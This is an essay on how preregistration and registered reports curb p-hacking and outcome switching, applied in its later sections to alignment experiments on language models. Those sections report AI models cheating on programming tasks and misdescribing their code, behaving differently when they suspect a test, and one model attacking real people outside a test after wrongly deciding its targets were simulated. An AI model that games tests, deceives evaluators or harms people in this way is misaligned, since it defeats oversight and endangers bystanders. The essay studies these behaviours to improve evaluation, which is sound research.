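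Suppose a developer finds that her training cuts lying by 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. Her z is 1.93, just short of the 1.96 usually required for significance. She then notices a few garbled answers and drops them, which raises the reduction to 6 points and z to 2.00. Dropping garbled answers may well be right, but if researchers look for them only after a near miss, published results will cluster just above 1.96, with fewer just below it. Journals that prefer significant results create the same pattern by rejecting near misses.

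The z-statistics from the economics trials had a visible spike just above 1.96, the significance threshold, and a small dip just below it. Brodeur and colleagues compared registered and unregistered trials using a *caliper test*, which looks only at results close to the threshold. Among the 3,870 results with a z between 1.46 and 2.46, those from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adjusting for the journal, the year and the authors' backgrounds didn't change the conclusion.

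They also estimated *publication bias*, expressed as how many times as likely a significant result was to appear in print as a non-significant one.

| Trials | Articles | Significant results likelier to appear by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered before the trial ended | 231 | 1.67 |
| Registered before it ended | 83 | 1.65 |
| Registered, without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Registered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

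Registration alone made no meaningful difference on either measure. Results near the significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant in registered trials with a plan than in those without one. This difference was statistically significant in four of the five versions of the estimate. It disappeared at the looser 10% threshold, which some economists also use.

#### Plans, or the people who write them

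These economists chose whether to write plans, so those who did may have been more careful or worked on topics where a plan is easier to write.

Trials with a plan had less bunching than registered trials without one, but they showed no clear advantage over trials not registered in time. If plans prevent p-hacking, trials with plans should have less bunching than both groups. The researchers who register without a plan may be the unusual ones. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration for field experiments since 2018, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some researchers might register as little as possible to gain credibility. The publication bias figures do favour plans over no registration, but they come from only 44 articles.

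The comparison of plans was also exploratory, since the team hadn't registered it and added it after suggestions from colleagues. In the 2022 version of the paper, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that studies with a complete plan were "significantly less p-hacked". In the abstract of the published version, they claim only "evidence consistent with" a reduction, which is a fairer description.

Their methods also detect only results that were moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it. A researcher who pushed a result from a z of 1 to a z of 3 would leave no bump at 1.96. Even if plans help researchers who choose to write them, they may help less once journals require them, because people who don't want a plan can write a bad one.

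The study is good evidence that a registry entry alone does little, and weaker evidence that adding a plan does more. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, by Pick, Takola and colleagues, overstates the result by citing it as showing that researchers avoided p-hacking only if they had a specific plan, particularly one with a power analysis (a calculation of the sample size a study needs). In the caliper tests, discussing statistical power made no difference.

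### Preregistered psychology papers

Psychology preregistrations are supposed to include plans, so if plans work, the effect should appear in that field. The evidence is disappointing. Pick and colleagues found only one comparison that kept ordinary preregistration separate from Registered Reports. In it, van den Akker and colleagues matched each of 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration with an unregistered study on a similar topic from the same year. The preregistered studies reported positive results 69% of the time and the others 68%. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference could have been due to chance.

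Preregistered studies had larger samples than the others (a median of 216 participants, compared with 116), and more of them had used a power analysis (55%, compared with 23%). Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have offset a fall in false positives. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference.

The way they counted results may have hidden a difference between preregistered and unregistered studies, however. For preregistered studies, they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. Unregistered studies had no plan, so they counted nearly everything in the results section, including side results that the authors may not have cared about. Authors have less reason to p-hack side results, so including them probably lowered the unregistered studies' share of positive results.

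Other comparisons are more favorable to preregistration. In one, the median effect was 0.16 in preregistered work and 0.36 in ordinary papers. In another, 48% of results were positive in preregistered work, compared with 66% in ordinary papers. But Pick and colleagues point out that both comparisons included Registered Reports in the preregistered group, so the stricter format may have produced much of the difference.

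The most likely reason for the weak results is that many of these plans weren't very specific and many researchers didn't follow them. Pick and colleagues cite several audits that found vague plans and undisclosed departures from them. O'Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023) reports that coders' agreement on the number of hypotheses in a plan was as low as 14% in one set of preregistrations. Readers can't tell whether a researcher dropped a prediction if they can't agree on how many she made.

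### Late and vague registrations

Medical journals have required registration for longer than anyone else, and investigators have learned to comply without committing to much by registering late or vaguely. Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, measured both practices in 486 trials from ten leading specialty journals. All ten journals endorsed registration, but 47 of the trials were never registered.

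Of the 439 registered trials, investigators registered 99 (23%) more than 30 days after they began enrolling patients, with a median delay of eight months. In 67 of them (15% of all registered trials), the delay was long enough for investigators to have seen the primary outcome in their first patients. One team planned to measure nasal polyps after two weeks and registered the trial 39 months after enrolment began. Only one of the 99 late registrations was acknowledged in the published article.

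Gopal and colleagues then compared the registered and published primary outcomes of 413 trials.

| Registered and published primary outcomes | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit difference | 249 | 60% |
| Different | 109 | 26% |
| Registered outcome too vague to compare | 55 | 13% |

An entry in the bottom row might list the outcome as "efficacy of intervention". The true share of vague registrations is probably higher than 13%, because the coders were lenient. If investigators registered "anxiety level" and published a score on the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, the coders recorded no difference between the two. But there are many anxiety scales, and the registered wording would have let the investigators choose whichever gave the best result.

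A researcher who wants to cheat is safer with a vague registration, because nobody can catch her switching away from an outcome she never specified. Vagueness can even make her look more faithful to her plan. Brodeur and colleagues found that economists' vague registrations covered 74% of the estimates they later published, while specific ones covered 68%. Almost any result fits under "female empowerment" or "business practices", two of the phrases Brodeur's team coded as vague.

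Investigators who registered on time were no more likely to stick to their outcomes. Registering on time may have made favourable findings less common (64% of trials, compared with 76% of those registered late or not at all), but the difference (p = 0.03) was not significant at the 0.006 threshold that Gopal and colleagues had set to allow for their many tests. A larger gap, between unregistered trials (89% favourable) and registered ones (64%), was significant. But most of the unregistered trials had enrolled fewer than 100 patients, and small trials reported more favourable findings in general, so registration may explain only part of the gap.

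Brodeur and colleagues' findings suggest that naming outcomes precisely isn't enough. Results from economists with specific registrations showed no less bunching than results from those with vague ones. A precisely named outcome still leaves the researcher free to choose the analysis. A better standard is whether a stranger could reach the same verdict as the researcher from the plan and raw data alone.

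### Registered Reports and the missing failures

The evidence for Registered Reports is much stronger. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that used a variant of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

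Another possible explanation is that researchers submit riskier hypotheses as Registered Reports. A journal that has promised to publish a null result is a good place to test an idea you suspect is wrong. Many early Registered Reports were also replications, often of findings that people already doubted. When Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications in an earlier version of their paper, the share of supported hypotheses in Registered Reports rose only to 50%. Riskier original hypotheses could still explain why the share was low.

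A rough calculation shows how much riskier hypotheses could explain. Suppose that studies detect a true effect 90% of the time, which is generous for psychology, and mistakenly find a false one 5% of the time. If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, then:

share supported = 0.90 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

If half the hypotheses are true, studies will support about 48% of all those tested, close to the figure for Registered Reports. If every hypothesis is true, they will support 90%. Ordinary papers reported 96%, which is more than honest testing would produce even then. Registered Reports might have a lower figure because they test riskier hypotheses, but that wouldn't explain why the figure for ordinary papers is above 90%. Some of the excess may come from counting partly supported hypotheses as supported, which was done for both groups. The rest probably comes from p-hacking and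 publication bias, though the comparison can't separate the two.

O'Mahony tested the result with better controls. The ordinary papers in the earlier study differed in journal and topic, so she matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, choosing the closest topic and design she could find. She also coded every hypothesis instead of just the first. Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. The gap looks smaller in sport and exercise science, where Registered Reports supported 70% of first hypotheses and ordinary papers supported 86%, but that comparison included only ten Registered Reports.

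Matching can't show how risky the authors thought their hypotheses were, or whether honest researchers prefer the format. Only a randomised trial could settle these questions, and Nosek et al. (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. Until such a trial has results, the case for Registered Reports rests on a very large difference in observational data and a clear reason to expect it, namely that authors no longer need a positive result to get published.

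Reviewers of Registered Reports can demand precise criteria, but they don't always do so. O'Mahony cites a later analysis by Scheel, which found that many hypotheses in the psychology literature were too unclear for readers to tell how the authors had tested them. O'Mahony notes that Registered Reports have this problem too.

### Objections to registering in detail

Detailed plans take time to write, which is hardest for junior researchers and those without assistants. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this burden but don't try to weigh it against the benefits. In a survey that Pick and colleagues describe, researchers, including some who had never preregistered, thought that preregistration greatly improved hypotheses, designs and analysis plans, and added only a little to project length and stress. These are opinions, and people who answer surveys about preregistration may like it more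 than most. But publication doesn't seem to take longer. Journals took an average of 258 days to accept the preregistered papers in van den Akker's study and 269 days to accept the others.

Researchers can depart from a plan openly, which addresses the common complaint that plans are rigid. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, predicted over 400 articles and about 20,000 test statistics in their plan, and disclosed in a footnote that they ended up with 314 and 15,992. Economists have also proposed publishing a short report of the results from following the original plan exactly, alongside a paper that can go beyond the plan.

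The objection with the most evidence behind it is that registration can give false reassurance. If readers trust a paper more because it has a registry number, and the number gives no information about how the researchers chose their analysis, registration may leave readers worse informed. Brodeur and colleagues worry about this, though they haven't measured how much weight readers give to registration. Readers can avoid the problem by judging the content of the registration document rather than the fact that a paper was registered.

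Critics also say that detailed registration stifles creativity. It suits exploratory work badly, but there is little sign that it makes confirmatory work less creative. Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which researchers rated Registered Reports above comparison papers on 19 criteria. The advantage was clear for rigour, but the two formats were statistically indistinguishable on novelty and creativity. Registered Reports only need to match other papers on creativity to answer the objection, though the Center promotes the format and so has an interest in the result.

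#### Registered Reports in AI

For a column in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's magazine, Gundersen looked for Registered Reports in AI and found none. Eighteen of the twenty top-ranked AI journals encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered Registered Reports.

He then tried to build a case against Registered Reports. One possible objection was that AI research is mostly theoretical and so has nothing to register, but his earlier survey had found that 81% of papers at the top conferences were experimental. Another was that AI research is already rigorous enough, but he cited checks of recommender systems, reinforcement learning and image generators in which many reported advances had failed to hold up. He admitted that he could not build any case against Registered Reports, at least for experiments that test a hypothesis.

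His practical worries are harder to dismiss. Most AI researchers publish at annual conferences with a single round of review and a fixed deadline, which leaves no time to review a plan before the experiment. The extra round often takes several months, and in a fast-moving field someone else may publish the idea first. The delay is a bigger problem now because a company can replace the model a researcher planned to test before reviewers finish reading her plan.

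Review can be faster. During the pandemic, nearly 900 scientists joined a network to review plans for COVID-19 research within a day or two of accepting a request, and the journals involved aimed to finish the first round in a week. Some journals also offer *results-blind review*, in which authors run the study first and then submit everything except the results. This removes the delay and stops journals from favouring positive findings. Authors can still p-hack because they have already seen their data, but posting a public plan before the experiment would help prevent this.

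AI companies often publish on their own websites instead of in journals, so the company decides whether anyone sees a failed result. Its plan therefore needs the promise that a journal makes in a Registered Report, which is to publish the result whatever it turns out to be. The company could set a publication deadline in the plan and state that missing it counts as a failure.

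## Registering an alignment experiment

A developer who tests a language model for honesty and dislikes the result can reword the prompt, switch models, change the grader or drop garbled answers, and have a new result within an hour. The registration for an alignment experiment therefore has to specify many details that a medical registration can leave out.

Standard machine-learning benchmarks and experiments on AI agents are both easy to rerun, but benchmarks leave researchers fewer choices because their test sets and scoring rules are fixed. For agent experiments, Vaccaro lists 31 choices. Some are easy to overlook, such as letting the model reason for longer in one condition, retrying only the answers that failed, or clearing the model's memory between trials.

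### One experiment run 2,430 ways

Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring combined every option for six of these choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or nothing |
| Distance of the anchor | 3: high, medium or low |
| How the anchor appears | 3: in a comparison, embedded in the text, or in passing |
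| Question | 5 |
| Outliers | 2: keep or exclude |

Multiplying the options gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions. She computed an anchoring index for each version. The index is about zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

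The full range is wider than what a careful researcher could credibly report. Each version uses one model and one question, which is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general, and averaging over the five questions would probably narrow the spread. Some of the variation may also be real, since models can differ in how prone they are to anchoring. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and doesn't try to settle whether language models anchor.

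Averaging doesn't remove the problem, though. With nine models, a researcher who wants to report that three models agree can choose from 84 sets of three. Readers would take the agreement as a sign that the finding is robust.

### Vaccaro's template, field by field

Researchers start the template with the exact model version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because "GPT-4" could refer to several versions. They also record the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how much answers vary between runs), and the limits on tokens, time and retries. Companies can change a model without renaming it, so researchers who use a model over the internet record the date of access. For a downloadable model, they record a digital fingerprint of the file and any compression applied to the model.

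Researchers then copy every prompt into the registration word for word, including system messages and worked examples, because small formatting changes can affect a model's behaviour. If the model searches documents, they name the documents and the search method.

The next item in the registration is the history of pilot runs: how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Readers need this history even when the final test uses fresh questions. Fresh questions guard against a lucky score, but if a developer registered the prompt that best suited her method, the method may have very little effect with the other prompts.

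For each confirmatory analysis, researchers name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. If a language model grades the answers, they also fix its version and instructions, and state what happens when graders disagree or refuse to grade. They decide beforehand whether to exclude, retry or count garbled answers, refusals and filtered answers.

Researchers who plan to check whether a finding holds across prompts, models or settings must list in advance every one they will test, and report every result. Vaccaro points out that testing three models and reporting all three gives much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked.

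The template also allows plans that depend on early results, if the researchers write the rule before seeing those results. For example, a task might turn out to be too hard or too easy. The researchers could specify in advance that they will add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

Finally, researchers state where they will share the raw answers and code, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro recommends archiving complete logs for commercial models, since it may be impossible to rerun the same model later.

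#### Objections to the template

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who argue that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. She replies that preregistration is needed more when runs are cheap, because researchers can more easily search for a pleasing result. A related objection is that AI researchers already share code, so anyone who doubts a result can rerun it. She answers that people can use shared code to reproduce the published version, but can't learn from it about the versions the researchers abandoned.

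Alignment research has an advantage over medicine because its experiments are cheap to rerun. A sceptic can change the prompt and see whether the result survives, as long as the model is still available and the sceptic has access to it. For outsiders, a company's internal models often meet neither condition, so a registered plan matters most for experiments on those models.

A dishonest researcher could also run everything first and register the version that worked. The template can't prevent this, but it would force her to lie about her pilot runs instead of just leaving them out. Vaccaro reports no trial of the template, so the closest evidence for it is that detailed plans showed a modest advantage in economics.

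### A plan in two stages

A developer who is still building a training method can't register all its settings, because she doesn't yet know which ones will work. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a solution for a related field, where researchers build models to predict outcomes. These researchers normally split their data into a training set for fitting candidate models, a validation set for comparing them, and a test set, used once at the end, for estimating how well the chosen model will do on new data.

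Researchers register the first stage before any training. They write down the research question, the outcome, the information the model may use, how they will build the training and test sets, any filtering, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. They may look at the data first, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome.

Researchers complete the second stage of registration after training and validation, just before opening the test set. They name the final method, its settings and its computing budget, list any secondary analyses, and state whether anyone has already looked at the test data. They also report any changes to the first-stage registration. Registering in two stages lets them keep improving a model for months without being free to redefine success.

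The first stage matters because the results can depend on how the problem is defined. Hofman and colleagues describe a study of how often people re-post messages on social media. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, largely because so few messages get that many. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success.

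#### Six doctoral students try it

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning apply the protocol in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey of American high-school seniors.

The students' main difficulty was committing to an exact plan before training. One wanted to register two definitions of the problem. Another considered filling in missing answers with either the average or the most common value. Several needed reminders to specify how they would transform the data, and some named a standard measure without saying how they would combine it across categories. One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the average because of the protocol.

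The second stage went more smoothly, but in interviews afterwards, only three of the six students said they would follow the plan if their model scored worse on the test set than they expected. The other three described steps such as changing the model's settings and trying again on the test data, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported every attempt.

All but one of the students saw value in the protocol. However, a study of six students, who worked on an assigned problem with researchers at hand to remind them, can't show that the protocol improves published research. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, notes that these problems appeared even though her team had just explained the purpose of preregistration, and concludes that "it's still an honor system". The students couldn't look at the test data early, because they received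 it only at the end. A developer can likewise rely less on honour by having a colleague keep the test questions until the developer has registered the second stage.

Two years earlier, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer had made a similar proposal to language-processing researchers in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). They searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared their own. For each kind of paper, they drew up questions for researchers to answer in advance. Before reading a system's mistakes, for example, researchers would write down which kinds they expected, how they would sample them and how many judges they would use.

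### A worked registration

Suppose a developer claims that her training method makes language models give fewer deceptive answers. She tests it on five models and registers this plan:

| Item | What she registers |
|---|---|
| Models | Five named versions, each tested before and after the training; all five count |
| Questions | 100 per model, the same before and after, none used during development |
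| Runs | One answer per question, no reruns |
| Grader | One version with fixed instructions, which marks all 1,000 answers together without knowing which came from trained models |
| Exclusions | None; refusals and garbled answers count as not deceptive, but the claim fails if they rise by more than 25 |
| Success | At least 50% fewer deceptive answers |
| Failure | Less than 25% fewer |
| Partial fulfilment | Anything in between |
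| Decision rule | The measured reduction decides; she publishes the 95% interval with it |
| Publication | Within 60 days, whatever the result |

Before the training, the models give 100 deceptive answers to 500 questions. Afterwards they give 60.

reduction = 1 − (60 ÷ 500) ÷ (100 ÷ 500) = 1 − 0.6 = 40%

The verdict is partial fulfilment, of the "lower degree" kind.

To find the uncertainty, she works with the logarithm of the ratio 0.6, because the errors of a ratio are more symmetrical on that scale. The standard error is:

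√(1/60 − 1/500 + 1/100 − 1/500) ≈ 0.151

The logarithm of 0.6 is −0.511. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a ratio between 0.45 and 0.81, so the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 19% to 55%.

The researcher has good evidence that the method has an effect, since the interval excludes zero. But the interval includes both values that would count as success and values that would count as failure. If her plan had required the whole interval to clear a threshold, the verdict would have been "undecided". Both rules are reasonable, so she has to choose one before seeing the result.

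The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although they came from the same questions. Suppose 50 of the 60 remaining deceptive answers came from questions that had also drawn deception before. Accounting for that overlap narrows the interval to between 27% and 51%, which rules out failure but does not quite rule out success. Asking more questions would also narrow the interval. With about 1,310 questions before and after, even the formula that ignores overlap would put the whole interval between 25% and 50%, if the rates stayed the same.

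#### Turning 40% into a success

Without the plan, she could have reached 50% in several ways.

| Change after seeing the result | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 40% |
| New grader version for the trained models only | 100 of 500 | 48 of 500 | 52% |
| More lenient grader for all answers | 90 of 500 | 44 of 500 | 51% |
| One model dropped | 80 of 400 | 37 of 400 | 54% |

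The switch to a new grader version could be accidental. Suppose she grades the first answers in March and the rest in June, and the company behind the grader updates it in between. The new version accepts statements that are misleading but technically true, which clears 12 of the 60 later answers. If it would also have cleared 20 of the 100 earlier ones, regrading everything with the new version gives 48 later answers against 80 earlier ones, and the reduction is 40% again.

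Regrading everything doesn't always help. Training might teach models to replace outright lies with vague answers. A grader that accepts vague answers would then pass more answers after training than before, in this case 16 instead of 10. The developer could defend either grader, so she has to choose one in advance.

The dropped model is harder to notice, because the four that remain all improved by at least half.

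| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 |
| B | 22 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 9 |
| D | 20 | 10 |
| E | 20 | 23 |

She might honestly believe that something went wrong with model E. Its answers may have been badly formatted, or it may be an older model that nobody uses. But the most useful finding in the table may be that the training doesn't help every model, and dropping E would hide it.

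Rerunning the test is an even easier way to get a favorable result. If a method actually reduces deception by 40%, each complete rerun with new questions has about a 12% chance of showing a reduction of 50% or more. A developer who runs the test five times and reports only the best result has nearly an even chance of reporting that her method cuts deception by at least half.

### Graders that change and tests that stand in

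Specifying a fixed version of the grader works only while that version exists. In a long study, the plan should also name a replacement, require the developer to keep every answer, and have the replacement mark all the answers again. The developer should publish both sets of marks.

The plan also needs a rule for overruling the grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. The grader flagged some runs as cheating, but these looked like false alarms after a quick read of the model's explanations. A closer read showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its code and that the grader had been right. A researcher who hoped for a low cheating rate could easily have stopped after the quick read. To guard against this, a developer can register that two people will read each disputed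 answer in full, including those the grader passed.

Even a perfect grader measures only what is in the test. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes its alignment measurements as covering "relatively surface-level properties" and acknowledges that many of the deeper questions are vague or ill-defined. In the worked example, the developer may write that five models gave 40% fewer deceptive answers to these questions, but not that they are 40% less deceptive. To make a broader claim, she could register a second test, built by someone else around a different kind of deception and not used in development, and require success on both.

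Tests can also make models look worse than they are in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled OpenAI's safety tests less well than similar situations from real use. Their finding is about how agents respond to warnings and obstacles, so it may not apply to deception, but it shows that a developer can't assume that test scores overstate how well a model behaves in use.

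### Models that suspect a test

People in a medical trial know they are in one, so investigators give the comparison group a placebo. A language model may or may not infer that it is being tested, and that inference may change its behavior.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own figure is much lower. Its audits gave 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

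These figures measure different things in different tests. UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and gave a high score only where suspicion of a test seemed to shape the model's choice. A plan that excludes "runs in which the model suspects a test" is therefore too vague. Depending on the definition, it could leave 20 of 500 runs or 285. At a deception rate of 12%, 20 runs would contain two or three deceptive answers, too few to support a conclusion.

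#### What the suspicion does

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

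Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance, but telling them its purpose did. Performance moved substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line added there also mentioned what the benchmark measured. If so, a developer should record both whether the model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is about.

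#### Excluding the suspicious runs

Suppose the developer in the worked example decides afterwards to count only runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. The training has made the models more suspicious, so 400 of the 500 runs from before training remain, but only 250 from after. Across all runs, there are still 100 deceptive answers before training and 60 after, but these could be split between the counted and excluded runs in different ways.

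| Runs counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 40% |
| Unsuspicious, if suspicion makes models more honest | 90 of 400 | 45 of 250 | 20% |
| Unsuspicious, if it makes trained models less honest | 80 of 400 | 20 of 250 | 60% |

The first exclusion produces a failure and the second a success. In both cases, the developer is comparing one set of questions before training with a different set after it, because the training affected which runs she kept. She would have this problem even with a perfect measure of suspicion.

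There is also a reason not to discard deceptive answers from runs in which the model suspected a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

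Good behaviour deserves less trust in a run where the model seems to suspect a test, since it may be behaving well because of the test. It is probably best to count every run in the primary outcome and deal with suspicion separately. The developer could register how she will detect suspicion and report its frequency before and after the training. If the frequency rises by more than 10 percentage points, she would downgrade a success to partial fulfilment of the "narrower setting" kind.

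She could also register a secondary outcome that measures the effect directly, by rerunning the test with a line that states its purpose. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of being tested but offers little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. She could also measure how well models can tell tests from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, alongside a test of whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research.

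### Registering a prediction without publishing it

If a public plan contains the test questions, a company may later train a model on them, and the model may then recognise the test, which is a problem medical researchers don't face. Alignment researchers can avoid it by publishing only a hash of the plan before the experiment. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. When the researchers release the plan afterwards, anyone can confirm that they didn't alter it.

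*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (September 2026), a study of how groups of language models arrive at the truth, used hashes in this way but kept them in its own project files. On 23 August the researchers recorded a predicted transition point of 0.435 ± 0.03 and the criteria for judging the main experiment. On 25 August they recorded the predictions of three hypotheses for a second experiment, and on 27 August a rule for choosing claims to test.

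A predicted range of 0.405 to 0.465 is precise enough for results to contradict it, which makes it much more useful than a prediction that the group's behaviour will change at some point. The researchers also state which of their other predictions they calculated only after the group experiments, so readers can give those less weight. But nobody outside the project could have confirmed the dates or known whether the folder once held other predictions. Posting the hash on a public registry the same day would have solved the first problem, and a registry that also collects null results would help with the second.

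### Whether alignment research is too young

Some researchers think that alignment isn't ready for pre-specified success criteria. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a shared measure of progress for researchers who look for hidden flaws in AI models. The measure is how much more often an AI agent finds a deliberately planted flaw with a new tool than without it. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. He argued that predicting which puzzles in physics special relativity would settle is about as hard as inventing special relativity. He also thinks that bad metrics are worse than none, because they lead junior researchers to optimise somebody else's proxy instead of trying to understand misalignment.

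Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, but replies that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, and that naming the problem in advance is better still when possible. He defends his own metric as one that might work, but admits that much is missing. His team had only one high-quality model with a planted flaw for open-ended audits, so they had to use it both to develop the agent and to test it. Building that model took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though he thinks another would now take 1.5 to 3. Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly supports the proposal, worries that planted flaws will differ too much from the kinds of misalignment that concern him most.

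Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a similar objection in language processing, where researchers have observed many effects they can't explain. The objection is that researchers should develop theories before running confirmatory experiments.

Ngo's argument is strong against telling a young field what to work on, but much weaker against registering a particular claim. A researcher who is still working out what counts as deception in a language model has nothing to register, and should call her work exploratory. Once she claims that a method cuts deceptive answers by half, she has chosen a measure and a threshold, and registration only requires her to choose them before the test.

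The thresholds can also be coarse. Fabien Roger, another commenter, expects that for a given auditing method and planted flaw, the method will usually find the flaw either almost always or almost never. If he is right, a researcher could register success as finding the flaw in at least 8 of 10 attempts and failure as finding it in 2 or fewer, and few results would fall in between.

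## Changing or retiring a criterion after it has been set

A developer may learn after registering a plan that 40 of her 500 test questions contain errors. If she sticks to the plan, her published result will be less accurate than if she changes it. But she might also want to change it because an early score disappointed her, and outsiders often can't tell which reason she had.

### Medicine's rule and a test for any change

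Medical journals let investigators change a plan if they say what they changed, when and why. CONSORT 2025, the latest edition of the guidelines for reporting clinical trials, applies this rule to important changes made after a trial began, including any outcomes or analyses that the investigators hadn't planned.

Readers need to know when a criterion was changed so they can work out what the investigators knew at the time. For example, investigators in a heart trial might add strokes to the primary outcome because too few patients are having heart attacks to give a clear answer. If the investigators already knew which group was doing better, the change may be the only reason the drug appears to work.

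Investigators often ignore the rule, as COMPare found, and a declared change can still be a bad one. Three questions help to judge any change:

1. Did it come before anyone knew the result?
2. Does it make the goal easier to meet?
3. Can readers still see the original criterion, and did somebody grade the result against it?

The table applies them to the developer who registered "at least 50% fewer deceptive answers" and measured 40%.

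| Change | Before the result? | Easier? | Original still graded? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 40 faulty questions | Yes | No | No, but still visible | Fair |
| Lowers the threshold to 35% before testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair, but a weaker claim |
| Lowers the threshold to 35% after measuring 40% | No | Yes | No | Outcome switching |
| Marks all answers again with a new grader and publishes both sets | No | Unclear | Yes | Fair |

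The third question is the most useful to outsiders because they can answer it without knowing what the developer knew or wanted. If the verdict on the original criterion stays on the scorecard, the developer can add any new criterion, and readers can decide which one they care about.

In a long project, it is harder to tell whether a team changed a criterion before knowing the result, because the team learns every week how the work is going. A team that extends a deadline with ten days left hasn't seen the final result, but it probably knows whether it will finish on time.

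Some criteria are triggers, which oblige a company to add safeguards once its models reach a certain capability. Raising the bar for a trigger makes things easier for the company, unlike with most goals, because it delays the obligation or avoids it altogether.

### How Anthropic's commitments became goals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that dates from 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said that these goals were not "hard commitments" and that it would "openly grade"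 its progress towards them.

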